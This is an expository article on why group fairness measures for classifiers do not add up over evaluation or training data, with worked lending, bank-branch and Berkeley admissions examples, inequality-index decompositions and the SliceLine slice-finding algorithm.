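# Why group fairness measures do not add up over data, and what this means for tracing model bias to training data

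## Group fairness measures and the claim that they are not additive

Group fairness measures are statistics that compare how a predictive model treats two groups of people, such as older and younger loan applicants. The simplest one subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. When a model shows a large gap, its developers may want to know which training records produced it. Researchers have built tools to search for these records, a task called fairness debugging. Other debugging tools use the model's errors to find problem data. Papers on fairness debugging argue that these error-based tools do not work for fairness gaps, because errors add up over data and fairness gaps do not. They usually make this argument in a sentence or two, where "add up" can mean at least three things.

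### Classifier, data and loss

A binary classifier takes the features of a case and outputs a prediction ŷ, which is either 1 or 0. In lending, 1 is the favourable prediction (the applicant is a good credit risk and gets the loan) and 0 is the unfavourable one. The true label y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. Developers fit the classifier on training data and then test it on evaluation data, which are examples not used in training. A protected attribute s, such as age, sex or race, splits people into a privileged group (s = 1) and a protected group (s = 0).

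A loss measures the error in the model's prediction on a single data point. The 0/1 error is 1 when ŷ differs from y and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns probability p to the label 1, the log loss is −log p when the true label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. For a borrower who repaid, the log loss is 0.22 if the model gave an 80% chance of repayment and 1.61 if it gave 20%. Learning algorithms minimise log loss or a similar loss because it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, while the 0/1 error jumps. Developers report the 0/1 error afterwards.

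For a dataset D of n points z₁, …, zₙ and a model with parameters θ, the average loss is

L(D, θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)].

Each record contributes one term, and no term depends on any other record. Accuracy has the same form, since it is one minus the average 0/1 error.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a lender has an evaluation set of 200 past applicants and knows how every one of them turned out. The counts are invented.

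| Group | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over (s = 1) | 72 | 8 | 18 | 22 | 120 |
| Under 45 (s = 0) | 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 80 |

The *demographic parity gap*, also called the statistical parity difference, compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction:

Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = 0).

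The classifier approves 90 of the 120 older applicants and 40 of the 80 younger ones, so the gap is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

Demographic parity ignores whether applicants would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match, and that it can rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, 67% of the older applicants and 50% of the younger ones repaid, so a model that predicted every outcome correctly would still have a gap of 0.17.

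Their alternative looks only at people whose true label is favourable. The *equal opportunity gap* is

Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) − Pr(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0).

The classifier approved 72 of the 80 older applicants who repaid and 32 of the 40 younger applicants who repaid. The gap between the two approval rates is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

*Equalized odds*, the stricter condition from the same paper, requires the two groups to have equal approval rates both among those who repaid and among those who defaulted. The classifier approved 18 of the 40 older defaulters and 8 of the 40 younger ones, a second gap of 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. Equalized odds therefore gives two differences, and combining them into a single number requires choosing a rule, such as taking the larger.

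The *predictive parity gap* turns the conditioning around and asks how often a favourable prediction is correct:

Pr(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = 1) − Pr(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = 0).

Among applicants who received loans, 72 of the 90 older ones and 32 of the 40 younger ones repaid. Both rates are 0.80, so the gap is zero. The same classifier on the same applicants therefore has a gap of 0.25, 0.10 or 0, depending on the measure, and anyone looking for the training data behind "the bias" first has to specify which gap they mean.

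All of these calculations use only the eight counts. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, true label and group, not on the other features or how the model works inside. The 0/1 error can be calculated from the same counts. The classifier makes 26 errors on older applicants and 16 on younger ones, 42 in all, or 21% of the evaluation set. The error rate is slightly higher for older applicants (21.7%), whom the classifier favours, than for younger ones (20%). Most of the errors on older applicants are loans to people who then defaulted. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals add equally to the 0/1 error, but a wrong approval raises the group's approval rate and a wrong refusal lowers it.

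### Holding training data responsible for a gap

*Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) gives a lending example that shows why someone would want to trace a disparity to training data. A data scientist trains a model on German Credit, a standard research dataset of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks. The model is about 91% accurate, but applicants aged 45 and over are about 10% more likely than younger ones to be rated good risks. She tries SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for ranking the input features that matter to a model's predictions, and learns that age, credit history and checking account status are important, but this tells her little about how to fix the disparity. If she knew which training records drove it, she could examine them. Some might have wrong labels, which an annotator could correct, or the data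 might include too few people of some kind, and she could collect more.

In German Credit, 74% of the older people are labeled good risks, compared with 64% of the younger people. A model that learned these labels well would show a disparity about as large as the one in the example. Whether that disparity counts as a fault depends on whether the labels are trustworthy, and determining that requires looking at the records.

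The Adult dataset holds census records of about 48,000 people and is usually used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, note that the income field for married people reports household income, and that the data contain more married men than married women. A model trained on these records links being a married man with high earnings. A ranking of features would show that gender and marital status matter, but it would not reveal the mistake in how the data were put together.

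Both papers make "responsible" precise through an experiment on the training data. Take a subset S of the training data, delete it, run the same learning algorithm on what remains, and measure the gap again on the same evaluation data. Write F(θ) for the original model's gap and F(θ₋S) for the gap of the model trained without S. The *removal effect* of S is

Δ(S) = F(θ₋S) − F(θ).

If deleting S and retraining lowers the lender's demographic parity gap from 0.25 to 0.10, the removal effect is −0.15. The same definition works for any measure, including accuracy and average loss, if that measure replaces F.

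The published versions rescale this number. Pradhan and colleagues divide the fall in the gap by the original gap and call the result causal responsibility, which here is 0.60. Surve and Pradhan reverse the sign and take absolute values of the gaps before subtracting, so their figure is −0.60. The absolute values matter when a deletion reverses the gap. Suppose deleting S changes the gap from 0.25 in favour of older applicants to 0.10 in favour of younger ones. By Surve and Pradhan's definition, the deletion has removed 60% of the bias, but Pradhan and colleagues would not count S as a root cause, because they require the new gap to be zero or positive.

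A subset can qualify as responsible even if every record in it is accurate, since the definition requires only that removing it shrinks the gap. Deleting all the training data also trivially satisfies the definition, because the classifier then guesses at random and has no gap. Pradhan and colleagues raise this case, and they score subsets by bias reduction relative to size to favor small ones.

A training set of 1,000 records has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to test by retraining the model without each one. Even if the search covers only subsets that a few conditions can describe, such as "female and aged 45 or over", the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features. Fairness debugging tools therefore estimate the effects of removing data, for instance with influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the result of retraining. If removal effects were additive,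 1,000 retrainings, each leaving out one record, would be enough to calculate the effect of removing any subset by adding up the effects of its records.

### The claim as its authors put it

The claim is an objection to slice finders, which are tools that search for slices of a dataset on which a trained model does unusually badly. A slice is the part of the dataset that satisfies a conjunction of conditions, such as "female and under 30". Pradhan and colleagues give two reasons why these tools do not answer their question. First, slice finders identify slices associated with model error, but do not show what would happen if the data changed. Second, they are "not directly applicable to fairness", because "bias due to a subset is not additive", whereas model error is. The first objection holds whether or not fairness gaps are additive, and is probably the stronger one. Later papers by Pradhan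 with Tanmay Surve rely more on the second.

The 2024 preprint repeats the contrast in its survey of related work, saying that slice finders deal with accuracy and log loss, which are additive, while group fairness metrics are not. In *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (2025), Surve and Pradhan write, "Unlike accuracy and empirical loss, fairness metrics are not additive", and conclude from this that their search cannot use downward closure.

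Downward closure makes it feasible to search large databases for frequent combinations. The rule works because adding a condition to a slice can only shrink it. If "no other debtors" covers 4% of the records and the search wants slices of at least 5%, then "no other debtors and renting" is also too small, as is every longer combination that includes "no other debtors", so the algorithm can skip them all. Surve and Pradhan still apply the rule to the size of slices, but they say they cannot infer a slice's contribution to bias from the contributions of the two broader slices that the algorithm merged to form it. Instead, they use a heuristic and stop expanding a slice when it contributes less to the bias than either of those two.

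Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) took a different view of fairness in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. They present their tool, Slice Finder, as a way to find slices with fairness problems without naming the sensitive features in advance. They say that it "supports any fairness metric that can be expressed as a scoring function", and they demonstrate it with equalized odds. This contradicts Pradhan and colleagues less than it might seem, because the two tools address different questions. Slice Finder holds the model fixed and searches for slices of the data where it performs worse, which is how Chung, Kraska and colleagues define unfairness, while Pradhan and colleagues ask which training records caused a gap between two groups that they chose beforehand. Still, "slice finders do not work for fairness" is too broad a summary of the dispute, since Slice Finder can be used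 with some fairness metrics.

### Three meanings of "additive"

None of the fairness debugging papers defines the word, and three definitions fit the way they use it.

A quantity M is *additive over evaluation data* if, for a fixed model, M(A ∪ B) = M(A) + M(B) for any two disjoint parts A and B of the evaluation data. This definition does not involve retraining or the training data.

A fairness measure is *additive over training data* if removing two disjoint training subsets S and T together changes it by the sum of the changes from removing each alone: Δ(S ∪ T) = Δ(S) + Δ(T). The equation compares models trained on all the data, without S, without T, and without both, with all four evaluated on the same data.

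A training objective, the quantity the learning algorithm minimises, is a *sum over points* if it has one term per training record, so that deleting a record removes its term and leaves the others unchanged. This property depends on how the model is trained, whatever measure is later used to evaluate it. Average log loss has this form, up to the factor 1/n, but adding a penalty on the demographic parity gap may produce an objective that does not.

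The published sentences do not make clear which of these is meant. Pradhan and colleagues write of bias "due to" a subset, which suggests removal effects, since their paper is about deleting training data. But they contrast this bias with model error, which slice finders add up for a fixed model. The same ambiguity matters more in the 2025 paper. Accuracy and empirical loss are sums or averages over the evaluation data, but the contributions that Surve and Pradhan want to infer from one slice to another are removal effects, each of which involves a different trained model. For their contrast to hold, the removal effects on accuracy and loss would have to add up over training data, and neither paper argues that they do.

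## Evaluation data: why errors add up and gaps between groups do not

Splitting a trained model's evaluation data into parts does not change the model's predictions. Its errors in the parts add up to its errors on the whole dataset, but its demographic parity gap on the whole dataset cannot be calculated from the gaps in the parts alone. The overall gap can be large even when no part has one. Both facts follow from arithmetic on the fixed predictions.

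### Errors add and accuracy averages

Let eᵢ be the model's error on record i, either the 0/1 error or the log loss, and let E(A) be the sum of eᵢ over the records in A. If A and B share no records, every record in A ∪ B lies in exactly one of them, so

E(A ∪ B) = Σ_{i ∈ A ∪ B} eᵢ = Σ_{i ∈ A} eᵢ + Σ_{i ∈ B} eᵢ = E(A) + E(B).

This works because each record's error does not depend on the other records. No eᵢ is negative, so adding records to a part cannot lower its sum. Some slice finders use this property to skip candidates.

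Accuracy is a rate, and rates combine differently. If A has n_A records, B has n_B, and n is their total, then

acc(A ∪ B) = (n_A / n) · acc(A) + (n_B / n) · acc(B).

The two weights are positive and sum to 1, so overall accuracy always lies between the accuracies of the parts. The lender's classifier was right about 78.3% of the older applicants and 80% of the younger ones, which gives 79% overall. Strictly speaking, accuracy is not additive, since 78.3 and 80 do not add up to 79; only the counts behind it are. When Surve and Pradhan call accuracy additive, they can only mean the counts or the weighted average.

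Accuracy on a whole dataset is a weighted average of the accuracy on its parts, which is enough to guide a search for problems. If overall accuracy is poor, at least one part must be as poor or worse, however the data are divided.

### Two parts with no gap and a whole with a large one

Suppose a bank has two branches that use the same model, and each branch handled 100 applicants. The numbers are invented.

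| | Group 1 approved | Group 0 approved | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A (first branch) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| Part B (second branch) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 |
| Both branches | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 36 points |

Each branch approves both groups at the same rate, but the bank as a whole approves one group more than twice as often as the other. The gap at each of the two branches is 0, so the sum and every weighted average of these gaps are also 0. Checking one branch at a time would not reveal the bank's overall gap.

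The same counts show that gaps in equal opportunity and predictive parity do not add up either. If all 200 applicants would have repaid, the equal opportunity gap equals the demographic parity gap, so it is also 0 in each branch and 36 points overall. For predictive parity, suppose instead that the bank approved all 200 and that the table shows how many repaid. The predictive parity gap is then 0 in each branch and 36 points overall.

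No formula can always give the combined gap from only each branch's size, overall approval rate and gap. Two other branches could also have 100 people each, but with 50 from each group. The first approves 40 of the 50 in each group, and the second approves 10 of the 50 in each. These branches have the same sizes, overall approval rates (80% and 20%) and gaps (0 and 0) as the original two. But together they approve 50% of each group, so their combined gap is 0, while that of the original branches is 36 points. A formula that used only those numbers would give the same answer for both pairs, so it would be wrong for at least one.

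Dividing the data into finer parts does not solve the problem. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) constructs an example in which an annotator treats the groups identically at every value of the features, yet a demographic disparity remains overall because the groups differ in how often each feature value occurs.

This problem is common in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their records. *FedFACT* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, defined on each organisation's own data, from global fairness, defined on the combined data. A bank could pass the local check at every branch and still fail the global one, as in the table.

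Conversely, gaps within subgroups can disappear in the overall figure. Suppose a model approves every older man and every younger woman and refuses everyone else, with equal numbers of all four kinds of people. The gap in approval rates between men and women is +100 percentage points among older applicants and −100 among younger ones. The overall gap is the ordinary average of these two gaps, so they cancel to 0, whereas nothing cancels in the bank example. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) uses the established term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases in which each broad group looks fairly treated but some intersections of groups are not.

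### An exact identity for the difference

The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition in 1955 that separates these two effects. For each part k, let pₖ be the share of group 1's members who are in that part and qₖ the share of group 0's members. Let rₖ and tₖ be the approval rates of group 1 and group 0 there. Each group's overall approval rate is an average of its rates in the parts, weighted by where its own members are, so the overall gap is

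G = Σₖ (pₖrₖ − qₖtₖ).

For any four numbers,

pr − qt = ½(p + q)(r − t) + ½(r + t)(p − q).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms pt and qr cancel. Applying it to every part gives

G = Σₖ ½(pₖ + qₖ)(rₖ − tₖ) + Σₖ ½(rₖ + tₖ)(pₖ − qₖ).

The first sum is the *within-part term*, a weighted average of the gaps in the parts. The second is the *composition term*, which is non-zero only if the groups are spread differently over the parts. The formula for accuracy has no such term.

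In the bank example, both branches have rₖ = tₖ, so the within-part term is 0. Branch A has 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and an approval rate of 0.8, so it adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the composition term. Branch B adds 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12. The total is 0 + 0.36 = 0.36.

With only two parts, the composition term is the difference between the groups' shares in part A times the difference between the parts' approval rates, where each part's rate is averaged over the two groups. Here that is 0.6 × 0.6. If either factor is zero, the overall gap is a weighted average of the parts' gaps. A random split of a large evaluation set will have almost no composition term, because both groups fall into the parts in nearly the same proportions. Slices such as "renting" or "unemployed" can have a large one, because protected groups often differ in such features.

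### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real case involves human decisions, but the arithmetic is the same. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley considered 12,763 applicants to 101 graduate departments and interdepartmental majors, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Of these, 8,442 were men and 4,321 were women. For that autumn, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women (*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2018), a gap of 9.7 percentage points.

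Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the data in *Science* in 1975. Among 85 departments, they found a statistically significant bias against women in 4 and against men in 6. When they adjusted for how hard each department was to get into, the pooled data showed a small but significant bias in favour of women. The six largest departments show how this happened.

| Department | Men: applicants | Men admitted | Women: applicants | Women admitted | Gap (men minus women) |
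|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −20 points |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | +3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | +4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | +14 |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted well over half of their applicants. In no department was the admission rate for men more than 4 percentage points higher than for women, yet across all six combined it was 14 points higher. The combined gap is therefore outside the range of the departments' gaps, whereas overall accuracy can never be outside the range of the accuracies on each part of the data.

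Kitagawa's identity, applied to these rounded percentages, splits the 14.2-point gap into a within-department term of −3.5 points and a composition term of +17.7. This split depends on the identity's convention of giving equal weight to the men's and the women's distributions over departments. With the men's distribution alone, the within-department term is −7.0 points, because so many men applied to department A, where women had a much higher admission rate. With the women's distribution alone, it is almost exactly zero. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights departments by all their applicants and gets adjusted admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. None of these calculations shows that the departments, taken together, favoured men, but whether they favoured women, and by how much, depends on the weights.

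The arithmetic also does not determine which figure measures discrimination. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of EU non-discrimination law, uses the Berkeley data to demonstrate *conditional demographic parity*, which compares groups within strata such as departments. This comparison takes the choice of department as given. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that Bickel and colleagues themselves wrote that socialisation and education steered women towards more crowded and less well funded fields. The overall outcome could then be unfair even if every admissions committee was fair. Discarding the composition term as a statistical artefact assumes that the part of the gap due to department choice is not unfair.

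### A gap is still a sum over people

It would be easy to conclude that a demographic parity gap has no contributions from individual records, and that would be wrong. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of evaluation records in the two groups. Then

F = Σᵢ aᵢŷᵢ, where aᵢ = 1/n₁ for people in group 1 and aᵢ = −1/n₀ for people in group 0.

The gap is a sum of one term per record, and it is linear in the predictions. The lender evaluated 120 older and 80 younger applicants, so each loan to an older applicant adds 0.83 points to the gap and each loan to a younger one subtracts 1.25. With 90 loans to older applicants and 40 to younger ones, the gap is 25 points, as before. The equal opportunity gap works the same way, except that only applicants who repaid have non-zero weights, which are 1/80 for older applicants and −1/40 for younger ones. These weights depend on the true labels, so they stay fixed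 when the model changes.

Other work relies on this linearity. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) writes demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity in a common form whose coefficients do not depend on the model but typically depend on group sizes. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) finds fair predictors by linear programming, which requires linear constraints. It imposes statistical parity through one constraint for the combined data and further constraints for the individual clients.

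Linearity also allows a gap to be divided among input features. SHAP expresses a model's output for each person as a baseline plus one number per feature, so the gap in the output is the sum of the gaps in those numbers. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* describes this and tests it on 10,000 simulated credit applicants, using a continuous risk score instead of yes-or-no decisions. In one run, the simulation under-reports women's default rates and distorts their job histories. The two errors offset each other, so the overall gap is too small to detect, but both errors are visible in the gaps for individual features.

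The gap between groups is not additive over evaluation data because each person's weight depends on the size of their group. Suppose the lender's evaluation set gains one older applicant, whom the model refuses. That person's own term is zero, since ŷ = 0, but the gap still falls from 25 to 24.4 points, because n₁ rises from 120 to 121 and every other older applicant counts for slightly less. A new record with no error would leave the total error unchanged. Accuracy also has a weight that depends on the whole dataset, 1/n, but it is the same for everyone, so multiplying by n removes it. No single factor removes both 1/n₁ and 1/n₀, unless the groups occur in the same ratio in every part of the data.

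A branch's own gap is different from its contribution to the overall gap. Branch A has a gap of 0 on its own, but with the weights for the whole bank its records contribute 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 to the overall gap. Branch B contributes 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. These contributions add up, but they are a poor guide to responsibility because they depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals. The gap in approvals also equals group 0's refusal rate minus group 1's. Counted that way, branch A contributes 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 and branch B contributes 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, so the total is the same but the two contributions are swapped. Error counts do not have this problem, because an error of zero has a fixed meaning.

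The gap is undefined on a subset that contains only one group, because one of the two rates it compares is missing. If the lender splits its evaluation data by age, each part is such a subset. So is the slice "female and under 30" when the protected attribute is sex. A slice finder can still compute the average loss there, or even on a single record, but a demographic parity gap needs at least one person from each group, and far more than that to be reliable. The slices of most interest for fairness often contain only one group, so this is a more serious obstacle to scoring slices by their own gap than the fact that gaps do not add up.

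Changing weights are less of a problem for fairness debugging. Pradhan and colleagues test the original and retrained models on the same data, so the group sizes and true labels stay fixed, and so do the weights. The change in the demographic parity gap from one model to another is therefore exactly the weighted sum of the changes in individual predictions. If the effects of removing training data do not add up, the cause must be how the predictions respond to retraining, not the formula for this gap.

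### Measures that lose linearity as well

The predictive parity gap does not have this form. Its denominators are the numbers of people the model approves in each group, which change when the predictions do. Of the 90 older applicants who received loans, 72 repaid, a rate of 80%. If the lender also approved the 8 older applicants who repaid but whom the model refused, the rate would rise by 1.6 points, to 80 of 98. If it instead approved the 22 older defaulters whom the model refused, the rate would fall by 15.7 points, to 72 of 112. The two changes sum to −14.1 points, but making both gives 80 of 120, a fall of 13.3 points. The same approvals change the demographic parity gap by 6.7 and 18.3 points separately, and by exactly their sum, 25 points, when made together. Changing the model alone can also make predictive parity undefined, if the new model approves nobody in one of the groups.

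Even demographic parity is no longer linear if we take the absolute value of the gap or replace the difference with a ratio. The lender approves 75% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones. One change, approving 20 more younger applicants, would raise their rate to 75%. Another, refusing 30 of the older applicants it now approves, would lower their rate to 50%.

| Measure | Original | More younger applicants approved | Fewer older applicants approved | Both changes |
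|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Absolute gap | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Younger rate ÷ older rate | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Either change alone lowers the signed gap by 0.25, and both together lower it by 0.50. Either change alone also eliminates the absolute gap, but making both leaves it at its original size. The ratio rises by 0.33 with either change and by 0.83 with both. Surve and Pradhan take absolute values before comparing models, so the effects of two sets of changed predictions on their measure can fail to add up even without a composition effect.

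Measures that take a maximum also fail to add up. The global demographic parity measure in FedFACT is the largest absolute difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, over all groups and predicted classes. Predictions for groups other than the one with the largest difference affect the measure only by shifting the overall rate, until another difference becomes the largest. The measure then depends on that difference instead, so the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

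Sampling noise also inflates the maximum gap when there are many groups. Suppose a model approves people at random with probability one half, and an auditor looks at ten groups of 50 people each. The true gap between any two groups is zero, but the highest and lowest observed approval rates will differ by about 22 percentage points on average. With groups of 500, they would differ by about 7. Splitting an evaluation set into smaller parts therefore tends to raise the maximum gap in each part, even if the model treats everyone alike. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, observe that researchers have put much less work into measuring such disparities rigorously than into defining and eliminating them.

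"Not additive" thus covers several different failures, and the measures differ in which of them they have.

| Measure | Linear in the predictions? | Always a weighted average of its parts? | Computable from counts or sums that add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes, by size | Yes: correct predictions, records |
| Average log loss | No: each term is a curve in the predicted probability | Yes, by size | Yes: total loss, records |
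| Demographic parity gap (signed) | Yes, with group sizes fixed | No | Yes: approvals and people in each group |
| Equal opportunity gap (signed) | Yes, with true labels and groups fixed | No | Yes: the same counts, among people who repaid |
| Predictive parity gap | No | No | Yes: repaid loans and all loans in each group |
| Absolute demographic parity gap | No | No | Yes |
| Ratio of approval rates | No | No | Yes |
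| Equalized odds, larger of two absolute gaps | No | No | Yes: all eight counts |

The demographic parity gap is linear in the predictions, unlike average log loss, so the usual contrast between additive loss and non-additive fairness measures holds only in the middle column.

Every measure in the table passes the last test. The eight counts from the lender's table (two groups, two true labels, two predictions) add over disjoint parts just as errors do. An analyst who stores these counts for every part can compute any of the measures for any combination of disjoint parts without returning to the individual records. FedFACT applies much the same idea across organisations. It keeps a separate table of true and predicted labels for each group at each client, and uses these tables to express both local and global fairness. The entries are proportions within a group and client, so combining them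 also requires the number of people in each group at each client.

The analyst cannot discard the counts and keep only the gaps. Keeping eight numbers per part instead of one makes a trivial difference to storage and computing time, but it matters for algorithms that infer one slice's score directly from another's.

### Inequality indices that do decompose

Economists faced a similar problem with income inequality and built measures to avoid it. A country's inequality is generally not an average of the inequality in its regions, since the regions may also differ in average income. *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures* (Bourguignon, 1979) defines a decomposable measure as one for which total inequality equals a weighted average of the inequality within subgroups plus the inequality between them. *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980) derives the whole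 class of measures with a property of this kind. Those that stay the same when every income is multiplied by the same positive number form a family with a single parameter.

A later theorem shows how restrictive the requirement is. In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, Shorrocks (1984) asked only that total inequality be computable from each subgroup's size, mean and inequality. Even then, every index that qualifies is a monotonic transformation of an additively decomposable one. The demographic parity gap is not an inequality index in this sense, because it depends on who belongs to which group, but the same test can be applied to it. It fails, because the two pairs of bank branches had the same branch sizes, approval rates and gaps but different overall gaps.

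Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, brought these indices to machine learning. They give each person i a benefit bᵢ that depends on the prediction and sometimes on the true label. For statistical parity, the benefit is 1 for any favourable prediction and 0 otherwise. For their own measure of individual unfairness it is ŷ − y + 1, so a person who gets an undeserved loan scores 2, a person whom the model judges correctly scores 1, and a person it wrongly refuses scores 0. They then compute the *generalized entropy index* of the benefits,

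I = 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1],

where μ is the mean benefit and α is a constant other than 0 or 1. In their experiments α is 2. For any division of the population into groups g, with sizes n_g and mean benefits μ_g, the index splits exactly:

I = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α · I_g + 1/(α(α − 1)) · Σ_g (n_g/n)[(μ_g/μ)^α − 1].

The first sum is inequality within groups. The second is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's mean benefit. The Gini coefficient, probably the best-known inequality index, does not split this way.

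The between-group component resembles a fairness gap, but it also depends on group sizes. Speicher and colleagues give an example in which two groups contain 70% and 30% of the people whose true label is negative. One classifier has false positive rates of 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller. A second classifier has the reverse, so it harms the smaller group more. The difference is 20 percentage points for both classifiers, but the between-group component is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. It is debatable whether this improves on the plain difference, since the same disparity counts for less when the smaller group bears it.

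They also prove that reducing the between-group component alone can raise total inequality. If the classifier with the lowest total inequality does not also have the lowest between-group component possible at the same accuracy, then minimising only that component must increase inequality within groups by more than it reduces inequality between them.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, apply the decomposition to recommender systems, where the benefit is how much exposure a seller or publisher gets in users' recommendations. On three datasets, covering video games, game publishers on Steam and breweries, they found methods with similar total scores where one method's inequality was mostly between groups and the other's was mostly within them. The ranking of methods also changed with α, which controls whether the measure gives more weight to providers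 with very little exposure or to those with a great deal. They caution that the split is statistical and does not identify what caused the inequality.

In the bank example, with α = 2 and a benefit of 1 for each approval, the index is 0.125 in branch A, 2 in branch B and 0.5 for the bank as a whole. Because the index is decomposable, the 0.5 splits exactly into 0.32 from inequality within the branches and 0.18 from the difference between them. But this total depends only on the overall approval rate. If the bank exchanged every approval between the two groups, reversing the 36-point gap, the index would still be 0.5. Measuring the disparity requires dividing the applicants by protected group instead of by branch and taking the between-group component, which is 0 in each branch but 0.065 for the two together.

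## Searching for slices: what additive errors make possible

A slice finder can have millions of slices to check. For each feature, a slice either includes all values or fixes one, so features with d₁, …, dₘ values give (d₁ + 1) × … × (dₘ + 1) possible slices, counting the whole dataset. Ten features with five values each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

These slices form a lattice, with the whole dataset at the top, slices with one condition on the next level, slices with two conditions below them, and so on. Dropping one condition from a slice gives one of its parents. "Renting and unemployed" has the parents "renting" and "unemployed", and contains exactly the people who are in both.

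Apriori, an algorithm that Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant published in 1994, searches such a lattice for large slices one level at a time. It counts the records that meet each single condition and discards the conditions that fall below the minimum support. It joins the survivors into pairs, counts those, discards the small ones, joins the remaining pairs into triples, and continues until no candidates remain. Downward closure lets it skip any slice that has a discarded parent. This rule holds because records can only add to a count, never subtract from it.

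### SliceLine: total error as a cap on the score

Errors are never negative either, so total error also shrinks down the lattice. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, use this to find the K slices with the highest values of

score(S) = α · (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / |S| − 1).

Here ē_S is the average error on the slice, ē is the average error on the whole dataset, and |S| and n are the sizes of the slice and the dataset. The first term raises the score of slices with above-average error, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores zero. To qualify, a slice must score above zero and contain at least σ records, where σ defaults to 1% of the dataset or 32 records, whichever is larger.

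The weight α must be above 0.5. A slice's total error cannot exceed that of the whole dataset, so its average error is at most n/|S| times the overall average. At α = 0.5, the penalty is therefore always at least as large as the reward. The paper's pseudocode sets α to 0.5 by default, which would return no slices, but most of the experiments use 0.95.

A slice can be no larger than its smallest parent, and its total error can be no higher than the lowest total among its parents. Its average error can still be higher than theirs, because size can shrink faster than total error. For example, if 60 unemployed applicants account for 20 errors, their error rate is 33%, but it could be 45% among the 40 without savings and 10% among the other 20. The score depends on this average, so a low-scoring slice can have a high-scoring child.

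Sagadeeva and Boehm get around this by calculating an upper bound on a child's score. They assume that the child's total error equals the lowest total among its parents, or the largest single error times the child's size if that is less. The only remaining unknown is the child's size, which must lie between the minimum size σ and the size of its smallest parent. The highest score over that range is the upper bound. It also applies to every slice further down, since their total errors are no higher and they have the same minimum size. If the bound is zero or less, or no better than the K-th best score so far, the algorithm skips the whole branch.

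Take the lender's 200 applicants and 42 errors again, with α = 0.95, σ = 32 and invented counts for two slices.

| Slice | People | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0 |
| Unemployed | 60 | 20 | 33% | 0.44 |
| Renting | 100 | 8 | 8% | −0.64 |
| Renting and unemployed | 32 to 60 | at most 8 | at most 25% | at most −0.08 |

The algorithm can fill in the last row without looking at the data. In the best case, all 8 errors fall on 32 people. That error rate would be above average, but not by enough to outweigh the size penalty. The same calculation applies to every other slice inside "renting", so the algorithm can skip the whole branch. If the renters had 10 errors, the bound would be 0.20. A search for the single best slice could still skip the branch, since "unemployed" has already scored 0.44. With 12 errors, the bound would be 0.48, so the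 algorithm would have to look at the data.

On a dataset of at least 3,200 records, the same settings let SliceLine discard all sub-slices of any slice that holds less than about 6% of the total error. This pruning requires the size penalty as well as additivity. Without the penalty, SliceLine could not rule out the children of a slice with at least σ misclassified records, because one of them might consist entirely of errors.

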